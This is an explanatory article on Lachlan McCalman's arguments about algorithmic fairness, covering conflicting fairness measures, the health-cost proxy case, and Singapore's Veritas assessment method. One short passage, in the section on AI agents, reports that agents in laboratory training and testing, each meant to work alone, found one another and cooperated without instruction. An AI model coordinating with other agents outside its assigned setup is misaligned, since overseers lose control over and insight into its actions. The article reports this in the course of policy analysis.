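# Lachlan McCalman on algorithmic fairness and explicit value trade-offs

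## The claim that algorithms pursue only the objectives they are given

Banks, employers and government agencies now use software to make or recommend many decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or which taxpayers face an audit. These automated decision systems usually rely on predictions learned from past data. The Australian machine learning engineer Lachlan McCalman argues that they pursue only the objective their designers set, which is a quantity to maximise or minimise, such as profit or average prediction error. Fairness affects what a system does only if someone writes it into the objective or into a constraint, which is a limit the system must stay within while it pursues the objective.

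McCalman has an honours degree in theoretical physics from the Australian National University and a doctorate in machine learning from the University of Sydney, according to his author page at The Conversation, *Lachlan McCalman*. He ran large scientific collaborations at the research centre National ICT Australia, then headed the Inference Systems Engineering group at Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO. The group's work for government included choosing whom to audit. IAPP's *Lachlan McCalman*, a profile from a privacy professionals' association, traces his concern with the ethics of AI to those years. He co-founded Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that researches and audits AI systems, and was its chief practitioner and later its chief technology officer. Gradient Institute's *Our Team* now lists him as co-founder and former CTO.

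### How training works

In *Ethics by numbers*, McCalman (2018) explains the claim by imagining a university that stops ranking applicants by their past marks and instead enrols those it predicts will do well once they arrive. The university has records of earlier applicants and the marks they went on to earn.

Engineers start from a model, a formula that turns the details of an application into a predicted mark. The formula contains parameters, adjustable numbers that fix how much each detail counts. During training, the software predicts marks for the students in the records, compares the predictions with the real marks, boils the errors down to one score, and adjusts the parameters to improve that score. McCalman describes the score in words, as accuracy on average. A common version is the mean squared error over *n* past students:

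average error = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all students, of (actual mark − predicted mark)²

That line is the whole objective. It has no term for which group a student belongs to, whether the professor marked fairly, or what a wrongly rejected applicant loses.

*Practical Challenges for Ethical AI* (2019), a Gradient Institute white paper by McCalman and seven co-authors, distinguishes learning systems from ordinary programs. A conventional programmer writes down the actions the computer should take, while the designer of a learning system writes down a goal and the software finds the actions that meet it. The designer may therefore have little idea how the system will behave, especially in unusual cases.

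### Four things that average accuracy misses

McCalman's first worry is that a model can be accurate on average but bad for a minority. In a male-dominated course, he writes, the algorithm might be 90% accurate overall but only 50% accurate for women. Here, "accurate" means right about whether a student will do well. Only those two figures are his; the others below are illustrative. Suppose the records cover 900 students, including 100 women, and engineers can choose between two models.

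| | Men (800) | Women (100) | All students | Men and women weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 95% | 50% | 90% | 72.5% |
| Rival model | 85% | 80% | 84.4% | 82.5% |

The first model is no more accurate than a coin toss for women. Training on average accuracy still selects it, because it is correct for 810 students and the other model is correct for 760. McCalman proposes changing the objective so that accuracy for women matters as much as accuracy for men, in which case the other model scores ten points higher.

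Equal weighting selects the rival model, which makes 30 more correct predictions for women but 80 more wrong ones for men, a trade-off that the percentages tend to obscure. It accepts this trade-off because it counts each woman as heavily as eight men. With these numbers, the rival ranks higher once women carry more than a quarter of the weight. In the plain average they carry a ninth, because they are a ninth of the students. If a third of the students were women and each model's accuracy for women and for men stayed the same, the rival would have the higher average accuracy and would be chosen even if nobody had considered fairness.

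Changing the weights cannot supply information that the records lack. If the first model fails women because so few of them appear in the data, collecting more data might help them without reducing accuracy for men. McCalman writes without qualification that raising accuracy for one minority group lowers it for another, but this holds only when engineers have already got everything they can out of the data.

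Engineers have better tools for addressing unequal performance than they had in 2018. *Beyond average*, by Barlow and Titherington, describes MCGrad, an open-source library that is also used at Meta. Engineers supply a model's predictions, the real outcomes and other data about each case. The library aims for multicalibration, which means that among people given a 70% chance of some outcome, about 70% should have it, both overall and within many different groups. This differs from McCalman's goal of equal accuracy, because predictions can be well calibrated for women and still be much vaguer for them than for men.

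McCalman's next concern is vagueness. Simple models return a single best guess, and a ranking based on it would treat two applicants with a predicted mark of 65 alike, even if the records hold hundreds of students like the first and hardly any like the second, who might plausibly earn anything from 45 to 85. More sophisticated models attach a level of confidence to each prediction, and McCalman suggests that the university could use this to give applicants with uncertain predictions the benefit of the doubt. That only works if the confidence levels are accurate, so he wants the objective to cover them too. Giving the benefit of the doubt is still a moral decision, and a lender might refuse a loan because of the same uncertainty.

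Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which Gradient Institute discuss in the white paper, shows the harm that ignoring uncertainty can cause. Welfare payments depended on what people earned each fortnight. Where recipients had not supplied fortnightly figures, the debt recovery system spread their annual earnings evenly across the year. A hypothetical recipient who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would be treated as earning $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had no work and rightly claimed benefits. The designers appear never to have estimated the error in this method, and the government sent large numbers of people notices for far more than they owed. Robodebt used simple averaging and involved no training, so the case supports the point about uncertainty but has little bearing on the point about learned objectives.

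A third problem is that the marks themselves may be biased. If professors marked a minority down, a model trained on their marks learns to do the same, and a more accurate model reproduces the prejudice more faithfully. McCalman would have the university change the objective to compensate, but the university first has to know by how much. The white paper describes a similar case in which hiring managers for childcare jobs preferred women to equally qualified men, and an algorithm learned from their decisions. It warns that such discrimination can be impossible to detect without data from another source. The university might need something like a set of anonymously marked exams.

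McCalman calls the last problem, conflicting priorities, the most difficult. His own fixes create such conflicts. Correcting for biased marking makes the model look less accurate, because it is compared with records that still contain the biased marks. Giving applicants with uncertain predictions the benefit of the doubt takes places away from applicants with firmer ones. He writes that combining such aims in one objective is "a complex issue of judgement with no single answer", and proposes that organisations appoint an "ethics engineer" to work on it.

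### The argument in steps

Drawn together from the 2018 article, which McCalman signed alone, and the white paper he co-wrote, the argument runs as follows:

1. Only the objectives, constraints and data that people supply affect what an automated decision system does.
2. The usual objectives leave out who benefits and who suffers harm.
3. Leaving this out is itself a choice, with consequences for the people concerned.
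4. So the people responsible for a system must specify fairness explicitly.

The opening premise is close to a plain description of training. McCalman put it more loosely in an interview that CSIRO's Data61 published as *D61+ Live*, where he remarks that algorithms "are going to do precisely what we tell them to do". The university example shows what is wrong with that wording, because nobody told the model to mark a minority down and the prejudice came from the data. The white paper's wording is more precise because it includes data alongside objectives and constraints, so it is the version worth testing.

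According to Gradient Institute, existing systems rarely take ethical considerations into account, and a typical system maximises a single quantity such as mean accuracy. The institute offers no survey to support this. It cites research on discrimination in patient triage, job screening, face recognition and web search, which establishes that such omissions happen, but not how often.

Their example of a bank shows how leaving a harm out of the objective affects decisions. A model estimates the probability that each applicant will repay, and the system approves whichever loans maximise profit. Suppose the bank gains $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $9,000 on a default (again, invented figures). Lending is profitable only when the probability of repayment exceeds 90%, so the system refuses everyone below that line. The calculation includes the bank's loss on a default but not the harm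 to a family that would have repaid and is turned away. The authors write that the system would also refuse every applicant from a racial minority if that maximised profit. A law against discrimination changes the outcome only if someone turns it into a constraint that the software applies, or checks the decisions afterwards.

Leaving ethics out of a system does not make it neutral, because any objective that adds up results for different people has to weight them. In the table above, average accuracy gives women a ninth of the weight, while equal weighting gives them half. Counting every student once is a respectable position, and many people would prefer it to a rule that counts each woman eight times. It still needs a defence, because it leaves women with a model no better than a coin toss. Such a result does not require bad intent, and the white paper describes malice as an unlikely cause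 of the harms it lists.

The conclusion that explicit fairness is necessary applies only when an organisation fully automates a decision and cares how its effects are distributed. The organisation could instead keep people in charge of the hard cases or decline to automate. The authors accept this, and when no one can encode a reasonable ethical intent, they take it as a sign that AI may be the wrong tool.

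Specifying fairness formally may also fail to give people what they want from it. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) proposes a framework for explaining why a system can meet its formal fairness requirements and still seem unfair to its users. Users also judge a system by their experience of the process and how the system treats them, and formal criteria capture little of that. The framework suggests what to study, so it does not show how often systems that meet formal requirements seem unfair. Still, a rejected applicant who never got a hearing may not be much reassured to learn that error rates were equal.

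### The call centre

When an organisation automates a decision, people are usually already making it under written rules, and the obvious course is to turn those rules into software. The white paper shows the danger of this with an invented call centre. A caller asks for more time to pay a bill, which the business rules do not allow. She then explains that she is a pensioner, that her partner has died suddenly, and that the funeral was expensive. A human operator may well grant the extension, but a simple automated system applies the rule and refuses.

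In practice, the company's policy was the written rule plus the operators' sense of when to break it, and only the rule was in a form that anyone could copy. McCalman makes the same point in the Data61 interview, where he says a human decision-maker might automatically take into account considerations that a machine will not "unless we tell them about it". Designers could add an exception for bereavement, but other people might call about a flood or a child in hospital, and the list of exceptions has no natural end.

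Discretion is not always kind, though. An operator who can bend a rule for one caller can refuse to bend it for the next because of the caller's accent or the operator's bad morning. The white paper lists tiredness and first impressions among the faults of human judgement, and gives avoiding them as one reason to automate. Automation therefore removes both mercy and arbitrariness. A company that wants to keep only the mercy has to find out what its operators were actually doing, which is not written in the rulebook.

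### The objection from language models

In 2018 McCalman compared the algorithms behind automated decisions to a pocket calculator and wrote that, by default, they do not understand the context in which they act. That was a fair account of a model that predicts marks or loan defaults, but it does not fit language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then adjust it, often using people's ratings of its answers. Human writing is full of condolence, complaint and argument about who deserves what, and a model that predicts such writing well picks up its patterns without anyone having to write an objective about funerals. If the pensioner's call went to a current language model, the model would very probably treat her loss as a reason for leniency, though whether she got the extension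 would depend on its instructions and on what the company allowed it to do. The white paper's claim that no one can expect common sense from AI systems "without representing these concepts explicitly in computer language" is now false for language models.

How much of the argument fails with this claim depends on whether the argument uses it to explain an algorithm's behaviour or to predict it. The claim still holds as an explanation, because a language model's apparent decency comes from its objective (predict the next word, earn good ratings) and its data. It fails as a way to predict behaviour. An outsider could work out from a profit objective that the imagined bank's system would ignore the harm of a wrongful refusal, but no one can work out from the objective "predict the next word" how a model will treat a customer who pays late.

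McCalman's later work moves in this direction. He and Tiberio Caetano, the institute's chief scientist, were the lead authors of *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023), a response to a government consultation. It distinguishes narrow models, which perform one task, from foundation models, which are large and general-purpose and include language models. A narrow model that detects credit card fraud cannot recommend a bad diet plan, but a foundation model's abilities are "not explicitly designed into the model". With enough extra computing power in training, a foundation model may turn out to unscramble words or converse in Farsi, and its developers cannot foresee which abilities will appear or be sure of finding them all before release. McCalman and his colleagues therefore want governments to regulate the development of the most capable models as well as their uses.

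They discuss dangerous capabilities, such as helping with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and leave unfair discrimination largely to existing law. They do not revisit the 2018 argument. But if developers cannot list what a model can do, they probably cannot list the norms it has absorbed either.

Gradient Institute's *Events* also lists McCalman as a speaker on the opportunities and risks of language models at a mid-2023 webinar for Tech Council Australia. His name is not on the institute's newer studies of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks and can work in groups. Those studies are *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

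AI agents are a harder case for McCalman's premise because they can do things nobody told them to do. A notice for a recent explainer, on the page for Gradient Institute's *Whose ethics?*, reports that agents in training and testing at leading AI laboratories, each meant to work alone, found one another and began to cooperate without explicit instructions to do so. This fits the premise fairly well if cooperating helped the agents complete their tasks, since they would then have been pursuing their objective by a route that nobody had thought to rule out.

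When an organisation buys a language model, some of the model's values come from outside the organisation. The imagined bank chose its profit objective and could have chosen another. A bank that uses a language model for loan decisions also takes on whatever values came from the training text, the raters and the model's developer. Harvard Magazine's *Taking the Fight for Equality into the AI Era* (2025) reports that the MIT scholar Catherine D'Ignazio made this point as a joke at a conference, asking who in the audience had had any democratic input into ChatGPT, and no hands went up. The joke isn't evidence about how a model treats loan applicants, but it points to the developers, whom the 2018 picture of an organisation and its own algorithm leaves out.

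There is therefore still a case for explicit limits, but for a different reason. Designers had to add fairness to the older systems, which otherwise had none, whereas with a language model they have to check what is already there. Polite replies in a single conversation are poor evidence of how fair the model is. Suppose it grants extensions to 60% of callers who speak fluent English and to 45% of callers in the same financial position who do not. Every refusal might sound considerate, and only a comparison of the two rates would expose the gap. Someone at the company would still have to decide how large a gap to tolerate and hold the system to that figure.

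## Fairness as a measurable quantity, and why its definitions conflict

Before anyone can limit the gap between two groups, they have to decide which rates to compare. The company with the late-paying callers could compare the share of all callers who get an extension, the share of reliable callers who get one, or the share of extensions that end in payment. Each comparison defines fairness differently, and a system can meet one definition and fail another. According to Gradient Institute's white paper, researchers have identified dozens of these definitions.

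Most definitions of fairness belong to three families. *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions* (Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2020), a technical paper for the Australian Human Rights Commission, uses one measure from each. Gradient Institute led the technical work, but McCalman did not co-write the paper. In the formulas below, *Y* is 1 if a person really is suitable and 0 if not, *Ŷ* is the system's prediction of *Y*, and *A* is the person's group.

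- Equal selection rates require P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A*), the share of a group that the system selects, to be the same for every group. If equal numbers of men and women apply for a job, interviewing 40% of the men and 30% of the women fails the test.
- Equal error rates require two shares to match: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A*), the false positive rate, and P(*Ŷ* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *A*), the false negative rate. A scholarship programme that picks 60% of suitable men and 80% of suitable women fails, because it misses 40% of the men and 20% of the women. (The technical paper checks only this half of the test, under the name "equal opportunity".)
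- Equal precision requires P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A*), the share of positive predictions that prove right, to match. A lender fails if 70% of the men it approves turn out to be suitable but only 50% of the women.

Selection rates are the easiest measure to check because they don't depend on who was really suitable, but for the same reason they can miss real differences between groups. The white paper asks whether child protection authorities should hold back from removing children in an Indigenous community with more evidence of serious abuse than a similar community nearby, so that the two removal rates match. Equal rates could leave some children in danger, though removal also does harm.

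A formula also needs a tolerance. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, cite the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule, under which no group's acceptance rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. The job example above also fails this rule, because 30% is only 75% of 40%.

### Deleting the gender column

Many designers would rather avoid all this by hiding the sensitive information. In the white paper's example, designers don't want their résumé-screening system to discriminate against women, so they delete the gender column. The system can still infer gender from other data that correlates with it. Deletion can even make matters worse. If total work experience predicts success, the system can no longer distinguish a woman who spent years at home with small children from a man who spent those years unemployed. The designers also can't use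 the data to check whether the system disadvantages women.

Lattimore and colleagues measured both effects by simulating an electricity retailer that predicts which applicants will be profitable and offers those applicants its competitive contracts. For each of five scenarios, they generated artificial customer records, typically 10,000, with a known flaw. They then trained a logistic regression on the records, a simple model that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of features.

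In one scenario, old records made women look less profitable than they now were, and the model selected suitable women 13% less often than suitable men. Removing the sex column still left a gap of 8%, because the model had put a large negative weight on browsing history that was typical of women. Retraining the model on current data closed the gap.

In another scenario, deleting age caused the disparity. Income predicted profitability well for older customers but poorly for people under 25. Without age or anything that correlated with it, the model had to treat both groups alike, and it selected suitable young people 9% less often than suitable older ones. Restoring age raised overall accuracy from 88% to 90% and reversed the gap, so that suitable young people were selected 6% more often. Whether to delete a column therefore depends on why it is informative, and designers can't find that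 out unless they keep it, at least for testing.

### Medical cost as a stand-in for need

Every measure that uses *Y* relies on the records containing what matters, but often they contain only a proxy for it. The white paper's main example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find those with the greatest health needs, but it predicted patients' future medical costs instead.

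Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

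This happened because, on average across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). The researchers attribute the difference to unequal access to care, which means less is spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. They then simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until those being swapped were equally ill. This would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

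### Why the measures conflict

Even with perfect records, the three measures usually cannot all hold at once, and simple counting is enough to show it. Take a group of *N* people, of whom a share *p*, the base rate, are true positives-to-be: they will do the thing the system predicts. If the system catches a share TPR of them (the true positive rate), it makes *N* × *p* × TPR correct positive predictions. Precision is the correct share of all positive predictions, so for every correct one there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ones by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who will not do the thing gives the false positive rate:

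false positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose a court uses software to predict which defendants will reoffend, and its precision and true positive rate are both 80% for each of two groups of 1,000 defendants.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
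|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80% of those) | 400 | 160 |
| All flagged (at 80% precision) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, yet someone who would never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. The court could lower that group's false positive rate to 5% at the same precision, but the software would then catch only 100 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 400. The court could instead let the second group's rate rise to 20%, but then half of that group's flags would be wrong.

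Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this formula to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high-risk as White defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally precise for both races. Both claims were true of the data, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, those base rates alone would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the White one. COMPAS also rated a larger share of Black reoffenders than White reoffenders high-risk, which widened the gap.

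Chouldechova also shows how such a gap leads to a difference in punishment. Under a simple rule, high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the two penalties were 12 months apart, people in the table's first group who would not reoffend would serve 1.8 months longer on average.

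Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions: a score of 70% means a 70% chance of a positive outcome in each group, the average score among people who turn out positive is the same in each group, and so is the average among people who turn out negative. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. A system that almost satisfies the conditions must be close to one of those two cases. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

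When groups have equal base rates, giving everyone the same score would satisfy all three fairness conditions, but it would not help the court distinguish one person from another.

The theorem also takes the base rates as given, which is debatable for COMPAS because courts record arrests rather than crimes. If police watch one group more closely, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. Better records might then reduce the conflict, but they would remove it only if the true rates were equal.

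### How a trade-off enters an algorithm

Engineers can build a fairness measure into training in two ways. With a constraint, they minimise the usual error but reject any model whose unfairness exceeds a limit. With a penalty, they add unfairness to the quantity that training minimises:

total = loss + λ × unfairness

Loss is the ordinary prediction error, and λ (lambda) is a weight that somebody has to choose. When λ is zero, fairness has no influence. In an example with three invented models, error is measured in percentage points, and unfairness is the gap in points between two groups' error rates. Training picks the model with the lowest total.

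| | Error | Gap | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 15 | 10 | 14.5 | 25 |
| Model B | 11 | 6 | 11 | 12.8 | 17 |
| Model C | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The penalty selects model A when λ is 0, B when it is 0.3 and C when it is 1. Here λ is the number of points of error the designer will accept to reduce the gap by one point. Moving from A to B adds one point of error and removes nine points of gap, so even a small λ justifies it. Moving from B to C adds three points of error and removes only six points of gap. A constraint that capped the gap at ten points would also select B. A constraint sets the largest acceptable gap, however much error that adds, whereas a penalty sets only the rate at which the designer will accept more error for a smaller gap.

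Gradient Institute's researchers worked on this for regression, where a system predicts a quantity such as an insurance premium instead of a yes or no. Counting right and wrong decisions no longer works there. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, a January paper that does not name McCalman, train a second model to guess each person's group from the prediction. If its guesses are no better than the groups' overall shares would allow, the predictions reveal nothing about group membership, and the regression version of equal selection rates holds. For *n* people, they estimate the information that predictions carry about the group as:

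information ≈ (1/*n*) × the sum, over all people, of log[(estimated probability of the person's group, given the prediction)/(that group's share of the data)]

When the prediction doesn't help identify the group, each ratio is 1, so its logarithm and the sum are both 0. The researchers rescale the result so that 1 means the prediction completely reveals the group. Similar estimates, which also use the true outcome, cover the other two families. This method detects unfairness that comparing averages can miss. In one artificial test, the predictions were more widely spread for one group than the other, and the error measure was 0.32, compared with roughly zero for a fair predictor.

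They also found that the measures conflict in real data. They predicted violent crime in 1,994 American communities and steadily raised the weight on an existing fairness penalty. The predictions depended less on race among communities with the same true crime rate, which is the regression version of equal error rates. But the average error rose, and the counterpart of equal precision no longer held, so the same prediction corresponded to different true crime rates in Black and non-Black communities. The heavy penalty had pulled all the predictions towards the average, so some of the extra equality came from making the predictions less informative for every community.

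The February paper, *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (Steinberg, Reid and colleagues, 2020), on which McCalman is fifth of six authors, turns these measures into penalties that training can use directly. The researchers compared the new penalties with two existing ones on the crime data and on records of 5,000 law students, whose grades they predicted. They used the same linear model throughout and scored it only on records held back from training. The new method balanced accuracy and fairness about as well as the best existing method, and trained much faster. With ten times as many records, it takes about ten times as long, while the older method takes about a hundred times as long. A simpler version of the penalty did badly on the crime data because it could not represent the relationship between predictions and race.

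This is early work on linear models and two standard datasets. Engineers now have ready-made tools such as MCGrad. Faster training makes it easier to try many values of λ, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

The white paper says that many fairness measures require a trade-off with accuracy, so designers must accept more errors overall to even them out between groups. In one sense this follows from logic, because a constraint leaves fewer models to choose from and so can never reduce the lowest achievable error on the training data. But it can also leave that error unchanged. Like McCalman's 2018 claim about minority groups, the argument assumes that the model was already the best available. It also assumes that the records are right.

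The electricity simulation shows how much depends on those assumptions. Lattimore and colleagues report accuracy for each group before and after correcting the flaw.

| Source of the gap | Remedy | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference in income | Lower threshold for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants | 91% → 91% | 87% → 79% |
| Outdated records about women | Current data | 93% → 93% | 88% → 93% |
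| Staff prejudice against south-east Asian Australians | Records without the prejudice | 94% → 94% | 93% → 94% |
| Too few customers under 25 | 900 more records of them | 94% → 95% | 87% → 90% |
| Age missing from the data | Age restored | 85% → 86% | 91% → 94% |

Increasing fairness reduced accuracy only in the top row, where the records were accurate and the groups really differed. In the other rows, better data improved both. The researchers introduced the flaws themselves, so the table can't show how common each kind is in real systems. Still, an organisation that finds a gap should look for a defect before accepting a trade-off.

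The lower threshold cut the gap in selection rates from 25% to 2%. But the shortfall in precision grew from 8% to 23%, because the retailer was now accepting more Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants who would not be profitable. These acceptances count as errors, although under the technical paper's assumptions the applicants are better off with the contract and the retailer will have to cancel some of their debts. The loss of accuracy is therefore largely a cost to the retailer.

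Accuracy is also a poor measure when the records are biased, as with the university's marks. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are suitable, but a prejudiced manager has recorded ten of those 50 as unsuitable. A model that classified every applicant correctly would score 90% against the manager's records, while one that copied his prejudice would score 100%. Making the system fairer would correct ten mistakes but lower its measured accuracy by ten points.

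*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so checking the health-care algorithm's accuracy by race would have found nothing wrong. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that Obermeyer's team then trained a new algorithm on patients' biological data instead of insurance claims, which reduced the bias by 84%. The later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating*, tests AEquity, a tool that helps developers choose a less biased outcome to predict before they build the full system. The study compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible outcomes, using records from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

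The white paper's claim is too broad if it means that fairer systems are generally less accurate. It holds when the system is well built, the records are sound, and the groups really differ.

Even when making a model fairer sacrifices little accuracy, someone has to make explicit choices. The electricity model would have kept rejecting suitable women until someone compared the groups and replaced the data. The fairness measures also conflict no matter how much accuracy is at stake. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the court has to accept either unequal precision or unequal error rates.

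Whether anyone notices a problem can also depend on the choice of measure. When the retailer's prejudiced staff refused south-east Asian Australians extra time to pay, the resulting late fees made those customers look unprofitable. The model then selected them 10% less often than other applicants. But the gaps in precision and in the selection of suitable people were only 1% because both were calculated from the same biased records, so an auditor who checked only those two measures would have passed the system.

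## Who decides what is fair, and the method built for Singapore's banks

Who chooses the fairness measure matters because the choice can determine whether a system passes an audit. In his interview with CSIRO's Data61, McCalman separates ethical questions from technical ones. The ethical questions are which notion of fairness suits a system, whose disadvantage counts, and how much profit or efficiency to give up for fairness. The technical question is how to build a system that implements those decisions.

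In practice the two overlap. A manager can't sensibly choose λ, the weight on unfairness in training, until an engineer has worked out how each setting would affect customers. And an engineer who uses arrests as a measure of crime has made an ethical choice, perhaps without noticing. Still, engineers who keep the distinction in mind are more likely to recognise which decisions to take to someone else.

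People often ask Gradient Institute whose ethics it will build into the systems it works on, and McCalman addressed the question in his post *Whose ethics?* (2019). In his later writing, he gives the decision to system owners, the people in an organisation responsible for a system's design, deployment and effects.

The 2019 Gradient Institute white paper, which he co-wrote, explains why responsibility should stay with senior people. Someone has to be accountable for a product or service so that people it harms can seek redress and the provider has a reason to avoid harming them. Senior people may not understand how an AI system works, so they may be tempted to pass accountability down to someone who does. The paper compares this to letting the worker who rivets the skin onto an aircraft decide its safety margin. The comparison is good, but it also points to a gap in the argument, because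 aviation rules set a minimum safety margin, so an aircraft company's executives can't choose whatever margin suits them.

### Four principles, five parts, 18 questions

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its FEAT principles in November 2018. FEAT stands for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. McCalman (2021), in *Assessing AI fairness in finance*, a post he signed alone, lists the four that deal with fairness. In plain words, they are:

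1. Automated decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the firm can justify it.
2. The firm should be able to justify any personal attributes it uses as inputs.
3. It should regularly review its data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintentional bias.
4. It should regularly review decisions to check that models behave as intended.

A bank can disadvantage a group and still comply with the first principle if it has a good enough reason. McCalman points out that the principles leave open what counts as systematic disadvantage and which fairness measure to use.

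MAS brought together more than 25 banks, insurers and AI firms, the Veritas Consortium, to put the principles into practice. A core team that included Gradient Institute, the AI firm Element AI and the banks HSBC and UOB spent 2020 developing a way to assess fairness. The consortium published the method and a set of case studies on 6 January 2021. The system's owners answer 18 questions, and an independent assessor uses the answers to judge how well the system follows the principles. Li (2021), in *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, a presentation by an MAS official, divides the assessment into five parts:

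- A: explain what the system is for and the setting it works in
- B: check whether the data or models contain bias that nobody intended
- C: measure how far the system disadvantages anyone
- D: give reasons for any personal attributes it uses
- E: review how the firm monitors the system

The lawyers Jamieson and Lai (2021), in *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics*, describe how HSBC worked through these parts for a simulated campaign to market unsecured loans. Foreign nationals' loan applications had been less successful in the past, so a system that learned from the old records might disadvantage them further. Adjusting their selection threshold could offset this. Using nationality was justified because hiding it from the system would have raised foreign nationals' rejection rate, much as deleting age hurt young customers in the electricity simulation. To monitor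 the system, HSBC proposed checking it for shifts before a campaign, watching its output during the campaign, and having senior managers review the results.

### Stating a claim and giving evidence for it

McCalman describes three ideas behind the design. The first is that owners should "stake a claim" by stating what fairness means for their system and how they will measure it, preferably while still designing the system. They must then give the assessor evidence that the system meets the claim.

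His reason is that people with good arguments disagree about fairness. Some employers use gender quotas to counter past and present discrimination, while others hide applicants' gender from the people hiring. Both groups call their approach fair, but they will hire different people. A method for a whole industry can't settle such disputes in advance, and in 2021, McCalman writes, no jurisdiction had yet mandated particular measures for particular circumstances. He concludes that the people responsible for each system must decide what is fair.

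That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. If no single measure suits every system, someone has to choose case by case, but that could be a regulator or a panel that includes customers. The American 80% rule for hiring shows that an official body can at least set a threshold that doesn't depend on what each employer thinks is fair.

The claim separates the question of what would be fair in this situation from the question of whether the system does what its owners say it should. People often argue about both at once. Suppose a bank claims that its campaign is fair if it selects foreign nationals at no less than 90% of the rate for citizens. An assessor can use the records to check whether the campaign meets that test, even if they don't think it is the right one. Critics don't need to see the records to argue that the test is wrong.

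*Assessing AI Fairness in Finance* (McCalman, Steinberg and colleagues, 2022), a four-page journal article, sets out the same three ideas. According to Gradient Institute's summary of the article, *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness*, it was a response to MAS's question about what a bank should do if society demands that its AI be fair.

### What a loan advertisement causes

The second idea is to derive fairness measures from a system's harms and benefits. Most standard measures count how often something happens and treat every instance as equally serious. But as McCalman points out, a cancelled credit card may be a nuisance to a wealthy customer and devastating to someone in temporary financial hardship. A bank that cancelled 2% of cards in each group would pass a test of equal rates while doing far more harm to the customers in hardship.

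Owners begin by listing the people their system affects and how it might harm or benefit them. They estimate how those harms and benefits are distributed across the population, and base their measures on the estimates. McCalman accepts that choosing whom to list is an ethical judgement, and that no formula can capture something like mental anguish.

Gradient Institute worked on the marketing case study with HSBC and Firemark Labs Singapore, part of the insurer IAG. The team started from the principle that if marketing leads people to take up a product they would not otherwise have had, the marketing system shares responsibility for the product's effects on them. By this principle, anyone judging a system that encourages people to smoke has to consider the effects of smoking. For the personal loan, the team measured how much marketing raised the default rate above that of "walk-in" customers,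 overall and for groups at particular risk.

Some invented figures show how such a measure could work. A bank picks 20,000 customers who might want a loan. It sends an advertisement to only a random half, so anyone in the other half who borrows is a walk-in customer. Each half includes 1,000 people the bank considers at risk.

| | All customers (10,000 in each half) | At-risk customers (1,000 in each half) |
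|---|---|---|
| Loans with the advertisement | 1,000 | 120 |
| Defaults among them | 80 (8%) | 24 (20%) |
| Loans without the advertisement | 400 | 40 |
| Defaults among them | 20 (5%) | 4 (10%) |
| Extra loans | 600 | 80 |
| Extra defaults | 60 (10% of extra loans) | 20 (25% of extra loans) |

The advertisement raised the default rate by three percentage points overall and by ten points for at-risk customers. These increases understate the risk of the loans it brought in, because some people who received the advertisement would have borrowed anyway. There was one extra default for every ten extra loans overall, and one for every four among at-risk customers.

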